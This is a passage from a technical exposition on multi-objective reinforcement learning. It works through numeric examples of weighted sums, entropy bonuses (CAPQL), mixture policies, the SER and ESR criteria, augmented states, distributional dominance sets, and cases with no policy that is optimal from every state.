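They present the result as a correction. They write that researchers had believed for more than a decade that stationary policies have irregularly shaped sets of values, and had blamed this for the failures of weighted sums. They cite the survey by Roijers and colleagues, among other works, for this belief. The correction is narrower than it sounds, because the 2008 result about weighted sums concerns deterministic policies and still holds. The survey also treats users who allow random choice and have a nonlinear utility function separately. Its solution for them is a mixture of deterministic stationary policies, each of which a weighted sum can find. The newer result adds that, as long as the user scores the value vector, fixed action probabilities in each state do just as well, so the agent does not need to draw a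 policy at the start and remember it.

### Improving one state at a time

Even when the front is convex, the usual method of improving a policy one state at a time can fail, and Lu and colleagues use their example to show why.

The policy that tosses a fair coin in both states has value (8.25, 5.25) from $s_0$. Raising $p$ by 0.1 changes the value by (−0.6, +0.6), and raising $q$ by 0.1 changes it by (+0.25, −0.05). Each change improves one objective and worsens the other, as does its reverse, so an algorithm that changes one state at a time and requires both objectives to improve would stop here. But raising $p$ by 0.1 and $q$ by 0.3 together gives (8.4, 5.7), which is better in both. A weighted sum avoids this problem because, for any fixed $w$, some change in a single state raises the score, and the standard algorithm continues until it reaches the edge of the parallelogram.

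The starting state matters too. The same joint change moves the value from $s_1$ from (12.75, 3.75) to (14.8, 3.5), which lowers the second objective. No change of policy improves both objectives from both states. If a policy counted as dominated only when another was at least as good from every state, every stationary policy in this example would be undominated, including the coin-tossing policy and the one worth (10, 2.5). The two starting states conflict because discounting makes a change in $s_0$ count for more when the agent starts there. With a discount factor of 0.7, some joint changes improve the coin-tossing policy from both states.

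Comparing policies from one starting state at a time is more useful, but among deterministic policies the result can depend on the state. The policy that always takes $a_1$ is Pareto optimal from $s_0$, but from $s_1$ it is worth (10, 3.5) and is dominated by always taking $a_0$, which is worth (15.5, 4). Lu and colleagues prove that if stationary policies may randomize and the agent keeps returning to every state, a policy that is Pareto optimal from one state is Pareto optimal from all of them.

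### Corners and ties

A user can't rely on trying different weights to find any given policy on the front, though Proposition 4 may suggest otherwise. Suppose the user needs an average of at least 10 in the first objective and wants as much as possible of the second. The best stationary policy has value (10, 4.5), and its weighted sum is the highest available only at $w=1/2$. At $w=0.499$ it scores 7.2445, slightly less than the 7.2515 of (6.5, 8). At $w=0.501$ it scores less than (12.5, 2). Every weight except 1/6 and 1/2 selects one of the three corners.

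At a weight of exactly 1/2, the policy ties for the best score with every other point on the edge from (6.5, 8) to (12.5, 2), all of which score 7.25. At 1/6, the points on the other edge tie in the same way. Maximizing the score therefore does not favor (10, 4.5) over any other point on its edge. Most algorithms would return a corner, since they look for deterministic policies and one of these is always among the best.

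A learning agent has the further difficulty of estimating the values. If it overestimates (12.5, 2) by 0.01 in one objective, that corner scores highest even at equal weights. The estimates change throughout training, so the agent can jump back and forth between policies whose true values differ by 6 in each objective.

Each point on this front is therefore among the best for some weighted sum, though it may tie with others. A user with a nonlinear utility function may want precisely the points in the middle of an edge. For example, if utility is the smaller of the two expected totals, the best deterministic policy scores 6.5, while the point (7.25, 7.25) on the long edge scores 7.25.

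### A bonus for random actions

Lu and colleagues bend the flat edges outward by giving the agent an extra reward at each step. This bonus is the same in every objective and depends on how random the agent's choice of action is. It equals $\alpha f(\pi(s))$, where $\pi(s)$ is the list of action probabilities in state $s$, $f$ is a strongly concave function and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. Strong concavity means that the bonus for the average of two different lists is larger than the average of their bonuses, by a margin that grows with the distance between the lists. The paper mostly uses entropy, $-\sum_a \pi(s,a)\log\pi(s,a)$, which is 0 for a deterministic choice and about 0.69 for a fair coin. The negative sum of squared probabilities has a very similar effect, but entropy is easier to estimate when actions are numerous or continuous.

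A tie between two policies now has a single winner, since a policy that averages their action probabilities earns a larger bonus than either. Proposition 5 says that each strictly positive weight vector selects exactly one point on the new front, that every point on the new front has such a weight vector, and that a small change in the weights moves the selected point only a little. (The weights may not grow or shrink without limit.)

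In the two-state example we can write down the best policy for each weight. The next state does not depend on the action, so only the immediate rewards and the bonus matter, and

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-4(1-2w)/\alpha}},\qquad q=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(6w-1)/\alpha}} .$$

The resulting values from $s_0$, without counting the bonus itself, are:

| Weight $w$ | No bonus | $\alpha=0.1$ | $\alpha=0.5$ |
|---:|---|---|---|
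| 0.40 | (6.5, 8) | (6.50, 8.00) | (7.36, 7.02) |
| 0.45 | (6.5, 8) | (6.61, 7.89) | (8.28, 6.16) |
| 0.50 | whole edge | (9.50, 5.00) | (9.46, 5.01) |
| 0.55 | (12.5, 2) | (12.39, 2.11) | (10.61, 3.87) |
| 0.60 | (12.5, 2) | (12.50, 2.00) | (11.48, 3.01) |

With $\alpha=0.5$, a weight of about 0.5225 gives (10.00, 4.47), nearly the point that our user wanted. The missing 0.03 is due to the bonus, which makes the agent occasionally take the inferior action in $s_1$. With $\alpha=0.1$ the loss practically disappears, but the weight has to be close to 0.504, and an error of 0.01 shifts the first objective by more than 1, compared with about 0.24 at $\alpha=0.5$. A much larger bonus is counterproductive, since at $\alpha=5$ equal weights give (8.50, 5.20), well inside the front. Proposition 5 guarantees full coverage of the modified front, but how close that front is to the original depends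 on $\alpha$.

Concave-augmented Pareto Q-learning (CAPQL) is the learning algorithm built on this idea. It trains one neural network to estimate each action's value vector and another to choose actions, and both take the weights as input. The algorithm draws weights at random during training, so a user can set them afterwards without retraining. For any fixed weights, the task is the same as in soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm that maximizes a single reward plus an entropy bonus.

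Lu and colleagues first ran CAPQL on the two-state example with $\alpha$ at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. They compared it with an earlier algorithm, MOQ, which is roughly CAPQL without the bonus. MOQ's estimates fluctuated near the corners and wrongly showed a gradual transition between two of them. CAPQL's estimates fluctuated much less with $\alpha=0.1$, and with $\alpha=0.5$ they closely matched the modified front.

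They then used four robots from the physics simulator MuJoCo: Hopper, Walker2D, HalfCheetah and Humanoid. They split the usual reward into two to four objectives, such as forward movement and a penalty for using the motors. They trained each method in five runs of roughly a million steps each, and each test averaged the weighted returns over ten randomly drawn weights. CAPQL learned faster and reached higher scores than its three competitors on all four robots. The paper reports the scores only as learning curves. The best $\alpha$ ranged from 0.005 for Humanoid to 0.2 for Hopper. In a separate comparison on Hopper with $\alpha$ set to 0.02, 0.07, 0.2 and 0.8, stronger bonuses made learning faster and steadier, but final performance fell at 0.8.

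These results are better evidence that the bonus stabilizes training than that it fills the front. The test score is itself a weighted sum, so when two corners tie, a method that always returns one of them loses no score. The weights also stayed within 22.5 degrees of equal weighting, which leaves out strongly one-sided preferences. Two of the competitors were further handicapped because they could use only a few fixed settings for each motor and stored 4,000 past steps for training, while CAPQL stored a million. The fairest comparison is with the third, a version of envelope Q-learning with continuous actions and the same general settings as CAPQL. CAPQL beat it too, and varied much less between training runs.

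### Drawing a policy once per run

Mixture policies avoid the search for an exact weight. In the two-state problem, learning with almost any weight between 1/6 and 1/2 produces the policy with value (6.5, 8), and any weight above 1/2 produces the one with value (12.5, 2). If the agent chooses between them at random at the start of each run, following the first with probability 5/12 and the second otherwise, its value is (10, 4.5). For the user who cares about the smaller of the two expected totals, probabilities of 7/8 and 1/8 give (7.25, 7.25). The user's utility function, which can be nonlinear, determines the probabilities after learning, and the learning needs only ordinary algorithms and deterministic policies.

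*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* credits this approach to 2009 work by Peter Vamplew and others. It is useful in practice because a finite set of deterministic policies, one for each corner, can produce a front with infinitely many points. With $m$ objectives, a mixture needs at most $m$ policies at a time.

A mixture and a stationary policy with the same value can produce very different runs. In the one-state problem with $\gamma=0.9$, an agent that tosses a coin between A and B at every step has the same value, (15, 15), as the mixture that tosses it once at the start. With a single toss, every run returns either (30, 0) or (0, 30), and the standard deviation of each objective is 15. With a toss at every step, the choices partly average out within each run, and the standard deviation falls to about 3.4.

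Some users, such as medical patients, cannot accept either kind of randomness. For this reason, *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* considers only deterministic stationary policies, although it acknowledges that weighted sums and mixing would be enough if randomness were acceptable.

One reply is that the objection concerns single runs. A patient is treated once and gains nothing from a good average over other patients, whereas a commuter who makes the same journey every day may reasonably care about the average. On this view, the mistake is to score the average when the user cares about each outcome. Banning randomness does not fix this, since a deterministic treatment can also turn out well for some patients and badly for others. But the reply does not cover every case, because a hospital may care about averages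 over many patients and still be unable to justify to one of them that a coin toss decided their treatment.

An agent can sometimes vary its behaviour over time instead of tossing coins, as it did when alternating between A and B. *Steering approaches to Pareto-optimal multiobjective reinforcement learning* (Vamplew, Issabekov and colleagues, 2017) presents two algorithms that learn such policies, and both performed substantially better than stationary deterministic policies. If the user rules out memory as well as random choice, the four corners of the parallelogram are again the only options. The policy with value (10, 2.5) is then Pareto optimal again, and selecting it requires a nonlinear function.

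## Three actions, one welfare function: scoring the average or averaging the scores

The users in the two-state problem applied their utility functions to the value vector, as SER requires. Under ESR they would have scored each run separately, and a different policy could have been best. *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a problem that has only one decision. The agent starts in $s_0$, where its only action gives a reward of (0, 0) and leads to $s_1$. There it chooses among $a_1$, with reward (9, 1), $a_2$, with reward (4, 4), and $a_3$, with reward (1, 9). The run then ends, and there is no discounting.

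The utility function is Nash welfare, the product of the objectives. Some authors instead use the sum of the objectives' logarithms, which ranks vectors in the same order. Nash welfare favours balance. For example, (5, 5) and (9, 1) have the same total, but their products are 25 and 9.

| Policy | Value vector | Product of the averages (SER) | Average of the products (ESR) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Always $a_1$ | (9, 1) | 9 | 9 |
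| Always $a_2$ | (4, 4) | 16 | 16 |
| Always $a_3$ | (1, 9) | 9 | 9 |
| Fair coin between $a_1$ and $a_3$ | (5, 5) | 25 | 9 |

The coin toss is best under SER and $a_2$ is best under ESR. Under SER, the coin toss scores 25 for its average return, (5, 5), but no run produces that return. Every run ends at (9, 1) or (1, 9), each of which is worth 9.

No weighted sum selects $a_2$. With weight $w$ on the first objective, the three actions score $1+8w$, 4 and $9-8w$. The first and third scores add up to 10, so one of them is always at least 5, which exceeds the 4 that $a_2$ scores. At equal weights the fair coin only ties with $a_1$ and $a_3$, like the points along an edge in the two-state problem.

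### Why the best average can require a coin

To confirm that no other policy does better under SER, let $p_2$ be the probability of $a_2$. The two averages add up to $10-2p_2$, because the rewards for $a_2$ add up to 8 and those for each of the other actions add up to 10. For a given sum, the product of two numbers is largest when they are equal, so the product of the averages is at most $(5-p_2)^2$. This bound is largest, at 25, when $p_2=0$, and the agent reaches 25 only by splitting the probability evenly between $a_1$ and $a_3$.

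In a plot, the attainable value vectors fill a triangle with corners at (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9). Points whose coordinates have the same product lie on a curve that bends towards the origin. The curve with the largest product that meets the triangle touches it at (5, 5), the midpoint of its longest side, where no deterministic policy lies.

We also can no longer rate the actions one by one. Suppose the policy's current averages are $(x,y)$ and the agent shifts a little probability to an action that pays $(r_1,r_2)$. The shift raises the product most for the action with the largest $y\,r_1+x\,r_2$, a weighted sum whose weights depend on the policy itself. For an agent that always takes $a_1$, the weights are 1 and 9, and the three actions score 18, 40 and 82, so $a_3$ looks best. Once the agent always takes $a_3$, the weights swap and $a_1$ looks best. An algorithm that keeps switching to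 the best-looking action will alternate between $a_1$ and $a_3$ forever. At the fair coin, the scores are 50, 40 and 50, and no shift helps. Kim and colleagues describe this as the main difficulty of SER, because the value of an action depends on everything else the policy does, so one has to optimize all the probabilities together.

Some nonlinear functions favor a deterministic policy. If $u$ is the sum of the squares, always taking $a_1$ scores 82 under SER, while the coin toss scores only 50. This function gives higher scores to extreme outcomes, and the coin toss averages two of them into a less extreme one.

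Under ESR, randomizing between actions never helps in this problem, because the score of a policy is $9p_1+16p_2+9p_3$, which is largest when the agent always takes $a_2$. Each action has a fixed score, much as in a problem with one reward. ESR becomes difficult when the agent has already received rewards before the decision.

### Why the past matters

Kim and colleagues change the first step's reward in the example from (0, 0) to (2, 0) and keep everything else the same. The three possible returns become (11, 1), (6, 4) and (3, 9), with products 11, 24 and 27. The best action in $s_1$ is now $a_3$, although the choices there are the same as before.

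Writing out the product shows why. Let $(c_1,c_2)$ be the accrued reward and $(f_1,f_2)$ the reward still to come. Then

$$(c_1+f_1)(c_2+f_2)=c_1c_2+f_1f_2+c_1f_2+c_2f_1 .$$

The first term is the utility of the past, which the agent can no longer change, and the second is the utility of the future on its own. If these were the only terms, the agent could ignore the past, but the last two terms combine past and future. When the agent has already received (2, 0), these two terms sum to $2f_2$, so having 2 units of the first objective makes the second more valuable. They add 2, 8 and 18 points to the three actions' own scores of 9, 16 and 9.

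For a general utility function, Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*, state the problem as an inequality. If $\mathbf c$ is the accrued reward and $\mathbf F$ the future return, then in general

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E\big[u(\mathbf c+\mathbf F)\big]\ \neq\ u(\mathbf c)+\max_\pi\ \mathbb E\big[u(\mathbf F)\big].$$

When the two sides differ, the single value the Bellman equation assigns to a state may depend on $\mathbf c$, and so may the best continuation.

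But the inequality alone does not make memory necessary. With a single reward and the utility function $-e^{-x}$, the two sides differ, but $-e^{-(c+f)}$ equals $e^{-c}$ times $-e^{-f}$. The past therefore multiplies the value of every option by the same positive number and does not change which continuation is best. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) proves that, for problems with one reward, a fixed number of steps and no discounting, linear and exponential functions are the only utility functions whose expectation dynamic programming can always maximize exactly without extra memory. Tracking the whole distribution of future returns, instead of one number per state, does not enlarge this class.

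Evaluating a fixed policy is easier than finding the best one. For the product, an algorithm can work backwards with three numbers per state: the expected future reward in each objective and the expected value of $f_1f_2$. These are enough to compute the average product for any accrued reward. Marthe and colleagues note that the variance and higher moments of a single return have similar recursions. Choosing the maximizing action is harder because the best action for one accrued reward may be wrong for another.

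### What memory is worth

Forgetting past rewards can make an agent do worse only if it can reach the same state with different reward totals. Suppose the first step gives a reward of (0, 0) or (2, 0) with equal probability. An agent that remembers which reward it received takes $a_2$ after (0, 0) and $a_3$ after (2, 0), and its average product is $(16+27)/2=21.5$. An agent that sees only the state does best by always taking $a_2$, which gives an average product of $(16+24)/2=20$.

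The loss can be much larger, as an example in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) shows. The first step gives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) at random, the agent then chooses between the same two rewards, and utility is the smaller of the two totals. An agent that remembers the first reward chooses the other one and ends every run at (4, 4). Without memory, it chooses wrongly half the time, even if it randomizes, so its average utility is 2 instead of 4.

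Under SER, an agent that may randomize doesn't need this memory. In the version with (0, 0) or (2, 0), it can take $a_1$ with probability 7/16 and $a_3$ otherwise, whatever it received first. Its averages are then (5.5, 5.5), with a product of 30.25, and no policy with memory does better. Memory does help a deterministic agent under SER, which can then use the random first reward to vary its action. Without memory, it again does best with $a_2$, for averages of (5, 4) and a product of 20. With memory, it can take $a_3$ after (0, 0) and $a_1$ after (2, 0), for averages of (6, 5) and a product of 30.

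Vamplew and Foale list cases in which an agent needs no memory because it always reaches a given state with the same totals. They include fully deterministic environments, but determinism alone does not guarantee this. The one-state problem with actions A, B and C is deterministic, yet an agent that has two steps and whose utility is the smaller total should take A and then B. It has to act differently in the same state, so it needs to know its totals or at least the current time step.

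An ordinary agent no longer needs the reward signal once it has finished learning, because its policy depends only on the state. An agent that relies on accrued rewards has to observe them for as long as it operates. This is easy in a simulator, but a robot may have trained with rewards measured by motion-capture equipment or thermal cameras that are not available where it works.

A learned model that predicts the rewards is only a partial substitute for observing them. In the example above, the model would predict the average first reward, (2, 2), so the agent could not tell which objective it is missing. Vamplew and Foale add a safe alternative that always yields a total of (3, 3). An agent that can observe its rewards should decline it, since it can get a utility of 4, but an agent that cannot should accept it, since 3 is better than an average of 2. They therefore recommend training the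 agent on the predicted rewards from the beginning if the real ones will be unavailable later.

### Paying the agent for each increase in utility

The usual repair for ESR adds the accrued reward $\mathbf c_t$ and the time step $t$ to the state. Vamplew and Foale trace the name "augmented state" to Peter Geibel, who used it in 2006 for the original state together with the discounted sum of past rewards. The accrued reward starts at zero, and after each step the agent updates it by $\mathbf c_{t+1}=\mathbf c_t+\mathbf r_t$. At the same time it receives an ordinary, single-number reward equal to the increase in utility:

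$$\tilde r_t=u(\mathbf c_t+\mathbf r_t)-u(\mathbf c_t).$$

Over a run of $H$ steps these payments add up to

$$\big[u(\mathbf c_1)-u(\mathbf c_0)\big]+\big[u(\mathbf c_2)-u(\mathbf c_1)\big]+\dots+\big[u(\mathbf c_H)-u(\mathbf c_{H-1})\big]=u(\mathbf R)-u(\mathbf 0).$$

Each intermediate utility is added once and subtracted once, so only the last minus the first remains. The first is the same for every policy, and for the product it is zero. The expected sum of the scalar rewards therefore equals the ESR score, up to a constant. Kim and colleagues prove this equivalence and conclude that any standard single-reward method can solve the augmented problem.

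To see the method at work, let the agent make the three-way choice twice in a row, with the product as utility. Dynamic programming begins with the second choice. The table gives the payment for each action, which depends on what the agent took first:

| First action | Accrued reward | First payment | Then $a_1$ | Then $a_2$ | Then $a_3$ |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $a_1$ | (9, 1) | 9 | 27 | 56 | 91 |
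| $a_2$ | (4, 4) | 16 | 49 | 48 | 49 |
| $a_3$ | (1, 9) | 9 | 91 | 56 | 27 |

After $a_1$, for example, taking $a_3$ brings the totals to (10, 10) and raises utility from 9 to 100, a gain of 91. The largest possible second gains after $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ are 91, 49 and 91, respectively. Adding the first gains gives final utilities of 100, 65 and 100, so the agent should start with $a_1$ or $a_3$ and then take the other. An agent that maximized only its immediate gain would start with $a_2$ and finish with 65. The gains add up to the final utility, but a large early gain doesn't mean that the agent has made a good choice.

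The second decision also removes the conflict between SER and ESR. Taking $a_1$ and then $a_3$ returns (10, 10) in every run, which is the best possible result under both criteria. The coin was useful under SER because an agent with only one decision could not take both actions to balance the objectives within a run.

Because the augmented problem is an ordinary Markov decision process, some deterministic policy is optimal by the classical theorem. Under ESR, an agent with memory therefore does not need to randomize, though the set of states is larger.

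The alternative is to give the whole of $u(\mathbf R)$ as reward at the end of the run, as *Risk-sensitive Semi-Markov Decision Problems with Discounted Cost and General Utilities* (2021) does for control problems in which the time between decisions varies. A run's total reward is the same under both schemes. Kim and colleagues choose the increments because they give an agent that learns from samples feedback at every step.

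If the original problem has a discount factor, the accrued reward must include it, as in $\mathbf c_{t+1}=\mathbf c_t+\gamma^t\mathbf r_t$, but the agent must add up the scalar rewards without discounting them again. The logarithm of zero is also undefined. Kim and colleagues avoid $u(\mathbf 0)$ by making the first scalar reward $u(\mathbf r_0)$, but the first vector reward in their example is (0, 0), so even this scalar reward would be minus infinity. Using the product instead of logarithms, or giving the whole scalar reward at the end, avoids the problem in this example.

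Agents trained with the two criteria also behaved differently in a taxi simulation. The taxi has 50 steps to serve two groups of passengers in distant parts of a grid, and deliveries for each group count as a separate objective. The agent trained for ESR consistently served both groups within a run. The agent trained for SER specialized in one group per run, and the group varied between runs. In one test, halfway through a run and after three deliveries for the first group, the ESR agent switched to the second group while the SER agent continued with the first. The simulation thus reproduces, on a larger scale, the coin toss, the balanced choice and the dependence on past rewards.

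### Transformations that reverse a choice

Under SER, the product and the sum of logarithms always rank policies the same way. Each policy has one value vector and therefore one score, and taking the logarithm, an increasing function, leaves the order of the scores unchanged. Under ESR, the two can rank policies differently because the agent averages the scores after the transformation.

Suppose the choice is between a sure (4, 4) and a fair coin that gives (1, 1) or (10, 10).

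| Utility function | Sure (4, 4) | Coin, SER | Coin, ESR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Product | 16 | 30.25 | 50.5 |
| Sum of logarithms | 2.77 | 3.41 | 2.30 |

Under SER, the coin wins with either function. Under ESR, it wins with the product but loses with the logarithms. The coin is worth as much as a sure (7.1, 7.1) under the product, but only as much as a sure (3.2, 3.2) under the logarithms. On a logarithmic scale, the difference between 1 and 4 is larger than the difference between 4 and 10, so the possible gain does not make up for the possible loss.

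The same thing happens in an example that Hayes and colleagues use to show that SER and ESR can disagree. One lottery returns (4, 3) or (2, 3) with equal probability. Another returns (1, 3) with probability 0.9 and (10, 2) with probability 0.1. With the sum of squares as utility, the first lottery is better under SER, by 18 to 12.02, and the second is better under ESR, by 19.4 to 19. If utility is instead the square root of that sum, which is the length of the vector, the first lottery is better under ESR too, by 4.30 to 3.87. The second lottery was ahead under ESR only because the sum of squares gives the rare return (10, 2) such a large utility.

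Under ESR, the utility function therefore describes both which outcomes are better and how much risk the user accepts to get them. As in standard expected utility theory, multiplying it by a positive constant or adding a constant doesn't change the best policy, but other transformations can. "Maximize Nash welfare" is thus a complete instruction under SER, but under ESR it leaves open which increasing transformation of Nash welfare to use. This ambiguity doesn't matter in the three-action example, because both outcomes of the coin toss are worse than (4, 4) under any increasing transformation.

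### When the utility function is unknown

Under SER, a planner who knows only that utility increases in every objective can rely on the Pareto front to contain a best policy, but under ESR the front can leave it out. The coin toss between $a_1$ and $a_3$ has the value (5, 5), which dominates (4, 4), so $a_2$ is not on the front once the agent may randomize. However, $a_2$ is still the best policy under ESR with Nash welfare.

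Hayes and colleagues compare whole return distributions instead of using Pareto dominance. For any vector $\mathbf v$, let $F(\mathbf v)$ be the probability that a run returns no more than $\mathbf v$ in every objective, so lower values are better. One policy ESR-dominates another if its $F$ is nowhere higher and somewhere lower, and the ESR set contains every policy that no other policy dominates. The coin toss and $a_2$ both belong to it. Neither dominates the other, since at (4, 4) $F$ is 0 for the coin and 1 for $a_2$, while at (9, 1) it is one half for the coin and 0 for $a_2$.

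One test of the idea used a problem with a single decision and five actions. One action returns (0, 1) with probability 0.4 and (5, 4) with probability 0.6, for an average of (3, 2.8). Another returns (2, 0) with probability 0.7 and (4, 5) with probability 0.3, for an average of (2.6, 1.5). Only the first action is on the Pareto front, but the ESR set contains both. A user who needs at least 2 units of the first objective in every run has good reason to choose the second action, because the first action falls short 40% of the time. A learning algorithm that counted how often each outcome occurred recovered the ESR set after about 100,000 trials.

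The ESR set rests on a claim by Hayes and colleagues that every user with an increasing utility function prefers a dominating policy. However, their proof for two objectives also assumes that $\partial^2u/\partial x_1\partial x_2\le 0$, so it covers only utilities for which an extra unit of one objective does not become more valuable as the other increases. The sum of logarithms satisfies this condition because its mixed derivative is zero, but the product violates it because its mixed derivative is 1.

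Suppose policy X returns (1, 2) or (2, 1) and policy Y returns (1, 1) or (2, 2), each with equal probability. Their values of $F$ differ only because Y has a one-half chance of returning no more than (1, 1), while X has no chance of doing so. X therefore ESR-dominates Y. But the average product is 2 for X and 2.5 for Y, so the ESR set excludes the policy that a user with this utility function wants. Hayes and colleagues present a second test, based on the probability of exceeding a given vector, as equivalent to the first. By that test X does not dominate Y, because only Y can exceed (2, 1). The two tests agree for a single objective but not in general for several.

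*Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Röpke, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) uses a stricter rule. One policy dominates another only if its $F$ is nowhere higher and its distribution is strictly better in at least one objective taken by itself. X and Y have identical distributions in each objective, so neither dominates the other and the planner keeps both. The remaining policies form the distributional undominated set, which always contains the whole Pareto front and so serves users of either criterion.

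The stricter rule still fails for the product in general. If X returns (1, 2.1) instead of (1, 2), it has a better distribution in the second objective and dominates Y, although its average product is still only 2.05. The theorem for the new set again requires the condition on the mixed derivative. This is awkward because Röpke and colleagues motivate the set with a patient whose utility is the product of a treatment's effectiveness and its comfort. One treatment returns (1, 0) or (0, 1) at random, and the other always returns (0.45, 0.45). The second has a lower average in both objectives but is better for the patient. The new set keeps it, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the set will always keep the best treatment for such a patient.

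Even for users whom the theorem covers, the set contains policies that nobody would choose. Röpke and colleagues remove some of them by also discarding any policy that a mixture of others dominates. The result, the convex distributional undominated set, still contains a best policy for every such user under ESR, but it need not contain the whole Pareto front. They measured the sets on randomly generated problems with two objectives, five of each size:

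| Problem | Policies in the undominated set | Also in its convex version | Also on the Pareto front | Average computing time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 states, 2 actions, 3 steps | 13 | 96% | 40% | 81 seconds |
| 10 states, 3 actions, 5 steps | 372 | 61% | 6% | 1.8 hours |
| 15 states, 4 actions, 7 steps | 639 | 53% | 3% | 17 hours |

The counts are approximate because the algorithm merges similar distributions when its sets grow too large. They still indicate how large the solution set can get under ESR when the utility function is left unspecified. In the largest problems, the Pareto front has about 20 policies and the convex set has more than 300, which is a long list for a patient to choose from.

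## A two-step chain: no policy that is best from every state

In the three-action problem, past rewards could change the best action under ESR. They can also do so under SER, even when the environment is deterministic and the agent has only one decision to make. Rodriguez-Soto shows this with a two-step chain. The agent starts in $s_1$, where its only action gives a reward of (1, 0) and leads to $s_2$. There it chooses between $a_2$, with reward (2, 20), and $a_3$, with reward (3, 1). The run then ends, and rewards are not discounted.

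The utility function is a Chebyshev scalarization with reference point (3.5, 20) and weights of 1 and 1/19. (Rodriguez-Soto also penalizes values above the reference point, but this makes no difference to the scores here.)

| Action in $s_2$ | Value from $s_1$ | Score from $s_1$ | Value from $s_2$ | Score from $s_2$ |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| $a_2$ | (3, 20) | −0.5 | (2, 20) | −1.5 |
| $a_3$ | (4, 1) | −1 | (3, 1) | −1 |

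An agent starting from $s_1$ does better by planning to take $a_2$, but an agent starting from $s_2$ does better by taking $a_3$. The forced first step from $s_1$ gives the agent one unit of the first objective, so $a_2$ falls 0.5 short of the reference point instead of 1.5.

Random choice improves both scores but does not remove the conflict. If the agent takes $a_2$ with probability $p$, its value is $(4-p,\ 1+19p)$ from $s_1$ and $(3-p,\ 1+19p)$ from $s_2$. The scores are

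$$-\max\big(|p-0.5|,\ 1-p\big)\quad\text{from } s_1,\qquad -\max\big(p+0.5,\ 1-p\big)\quad\text{from } s_2 .$$

Each score is highest where its two terms are equal, which is at $p=0.75$ from $s_1$ and at $p=0.25$ from $s_2$.

| Probability of $a_2$ | Score from $s_1$ | Score from $s_2$ |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | **−0.75** |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 0.75 | **−0.25** | −1.25 |
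| 1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

Between 0.25 and 0.75, any change in $p$ that raises one score lowers the other by the same amount.

### Why the agent abandons its plan

In the chain, switching to a better action in one state can lower the value of another state, which cannot happen with a single reward. If the agent switches from $a_2$ to $a_3$, the score from $s_2$ rises from −1.5 to −1, but the score from $s_1$ falls from −0.5 to −1. An algorithm that chooses each state's action by the score from that state will therefore make the switch and lower the score of the whole run.

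The value vectors satisfy a Bellman equation, but the scores do not. The policies with $p=0$ and $p=0.5$ both score −1 from $s_2$, but from $s_1$ the first scores −1 and the second −0.5. The immediate reward and the score of the next state are therefore not enough to compute the score of the current state.

The same conflict can make an agent abandon its plan. Suppose it decides in $s_1$ to take $a_2$ with probability 0.75. When it reaches $s_2$, it applies the utility function again, but only to the rewards still to come, and changes the probability to 0.25. Its value from $s_1$ is then (3.75, 5.75), which scores −0.75 instead of the −0.25 it had planned for. The agent changes its plan without learning anything new, since it knew from the start that it would receive (1, 0).

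In this chain, the agent can avoid changing its plan by including the earlier reward (1, 0) when it computes the score in $s_2$, as an agent with an augmented state does under ESR. When earlier rewards are random, remembering them is not enough under SER, because the utility function applies to an average that includes runs where those rewards turned out differently. The agent then has to keep to its original plan, even if it would choose differently after seeing the earlier rewards.

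Rodriguez-Soto calls a policy "contradictory" if it is optimal from the start but takes actions that are suboptimal from later states. He argues that algorithms should check for this, because one that evaluates policies only from the starting state cannot distinguish such a policy from one that is optimal everywhere. The policy with $p=0.75$ has nothing wrong with it if every run starts in $s_1$ and the user cares about the average total, because the score from $s_2$ alone leaves out a unit that the user already has. The conflict is real if the agent reapplies the function during a run, or if some runs start in $s_2$ and the user wants the best result for those as well.

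If the starting state is random, the user could also score the average over all runs. If half the runs start in each state, the average value is $(3.5-p,\ 1+19p)$, and the best probability is 0.5. Rodriguez-Soto's Theorem 1 shows that a random start is no harder in principle than a fixed one. The proof adds a new starting state with a single action, which leads to each original starting state with its original probability.

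### Increasing functions without an optimal policy

The conflict in the chain does not come from the sharp corner of the Chebyshev function. For his Theorem 2, Rodriguez-Soto uses the same chain with

$$u(x,y)=\sqrt{x^2+1}+\frac{y}{20},$$

which is smooth and, for positive $x$, strictly increasing in both objectives. Compared with $a_2$, action $a_3$ gives one more unit of the first objective and 19 fewer of the second. The 19 units are always worth 0.95. The extra unit is worth 0.926 from $s_2$, where it raises $x$ from 2 to 3, and 0.961 from $s_1$, where it raises $x$ from 3 to 4. The agent should therefore take $a_2$ from $s_2$ but $a_3$ from $s_1$, the reverse of the Chebyshev case.

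Choosing actions at random doesn't help either. The utility function is convex, so it is never higher on the segment between two value vectors than at the better endpoint. The optimum from each state is unique, and no single probability is best from both states. By the theorem, a finite problem with a smooth, strictly increasing utility function may have no policy that is optimal from every state.

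The proof considers only policies that act the same way in $s_2$ wherever the run began. A policy that also depends on the starting state can take $a_3$ in runs from $s_1$ and $a_2$ in runs from $s_2$, which makes it optimal from both. But in runs from $s_1$, it still takes an action in $s_2$ that would be suboptimal if the run had started there.

Theorem 3 gives an example with no optimal policy even from a single starting state. The agent makes one choice, between a reward of (1, 0) and a reward of (0, 1), and the utility function is

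$$u(x,y)=\frac{x}{2}+y+\mathbf 1\{x>0\},$$

where the last term is 1 if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. An agent that chooses (1, 0) with probability $p$ has the value $(p,\ 1-p)$. For any positive $p$ this scores $2-p/2$, so a probability of 0.1 scores 1.95 and a probability of 0.01 scores 1.995. Smaller probabilities are always better, but at $p=0$ the bonus disappears and the score drops to 1. The scores come as close to 2 as one likes without reaching it, and memory cannot help because there is only one decision.

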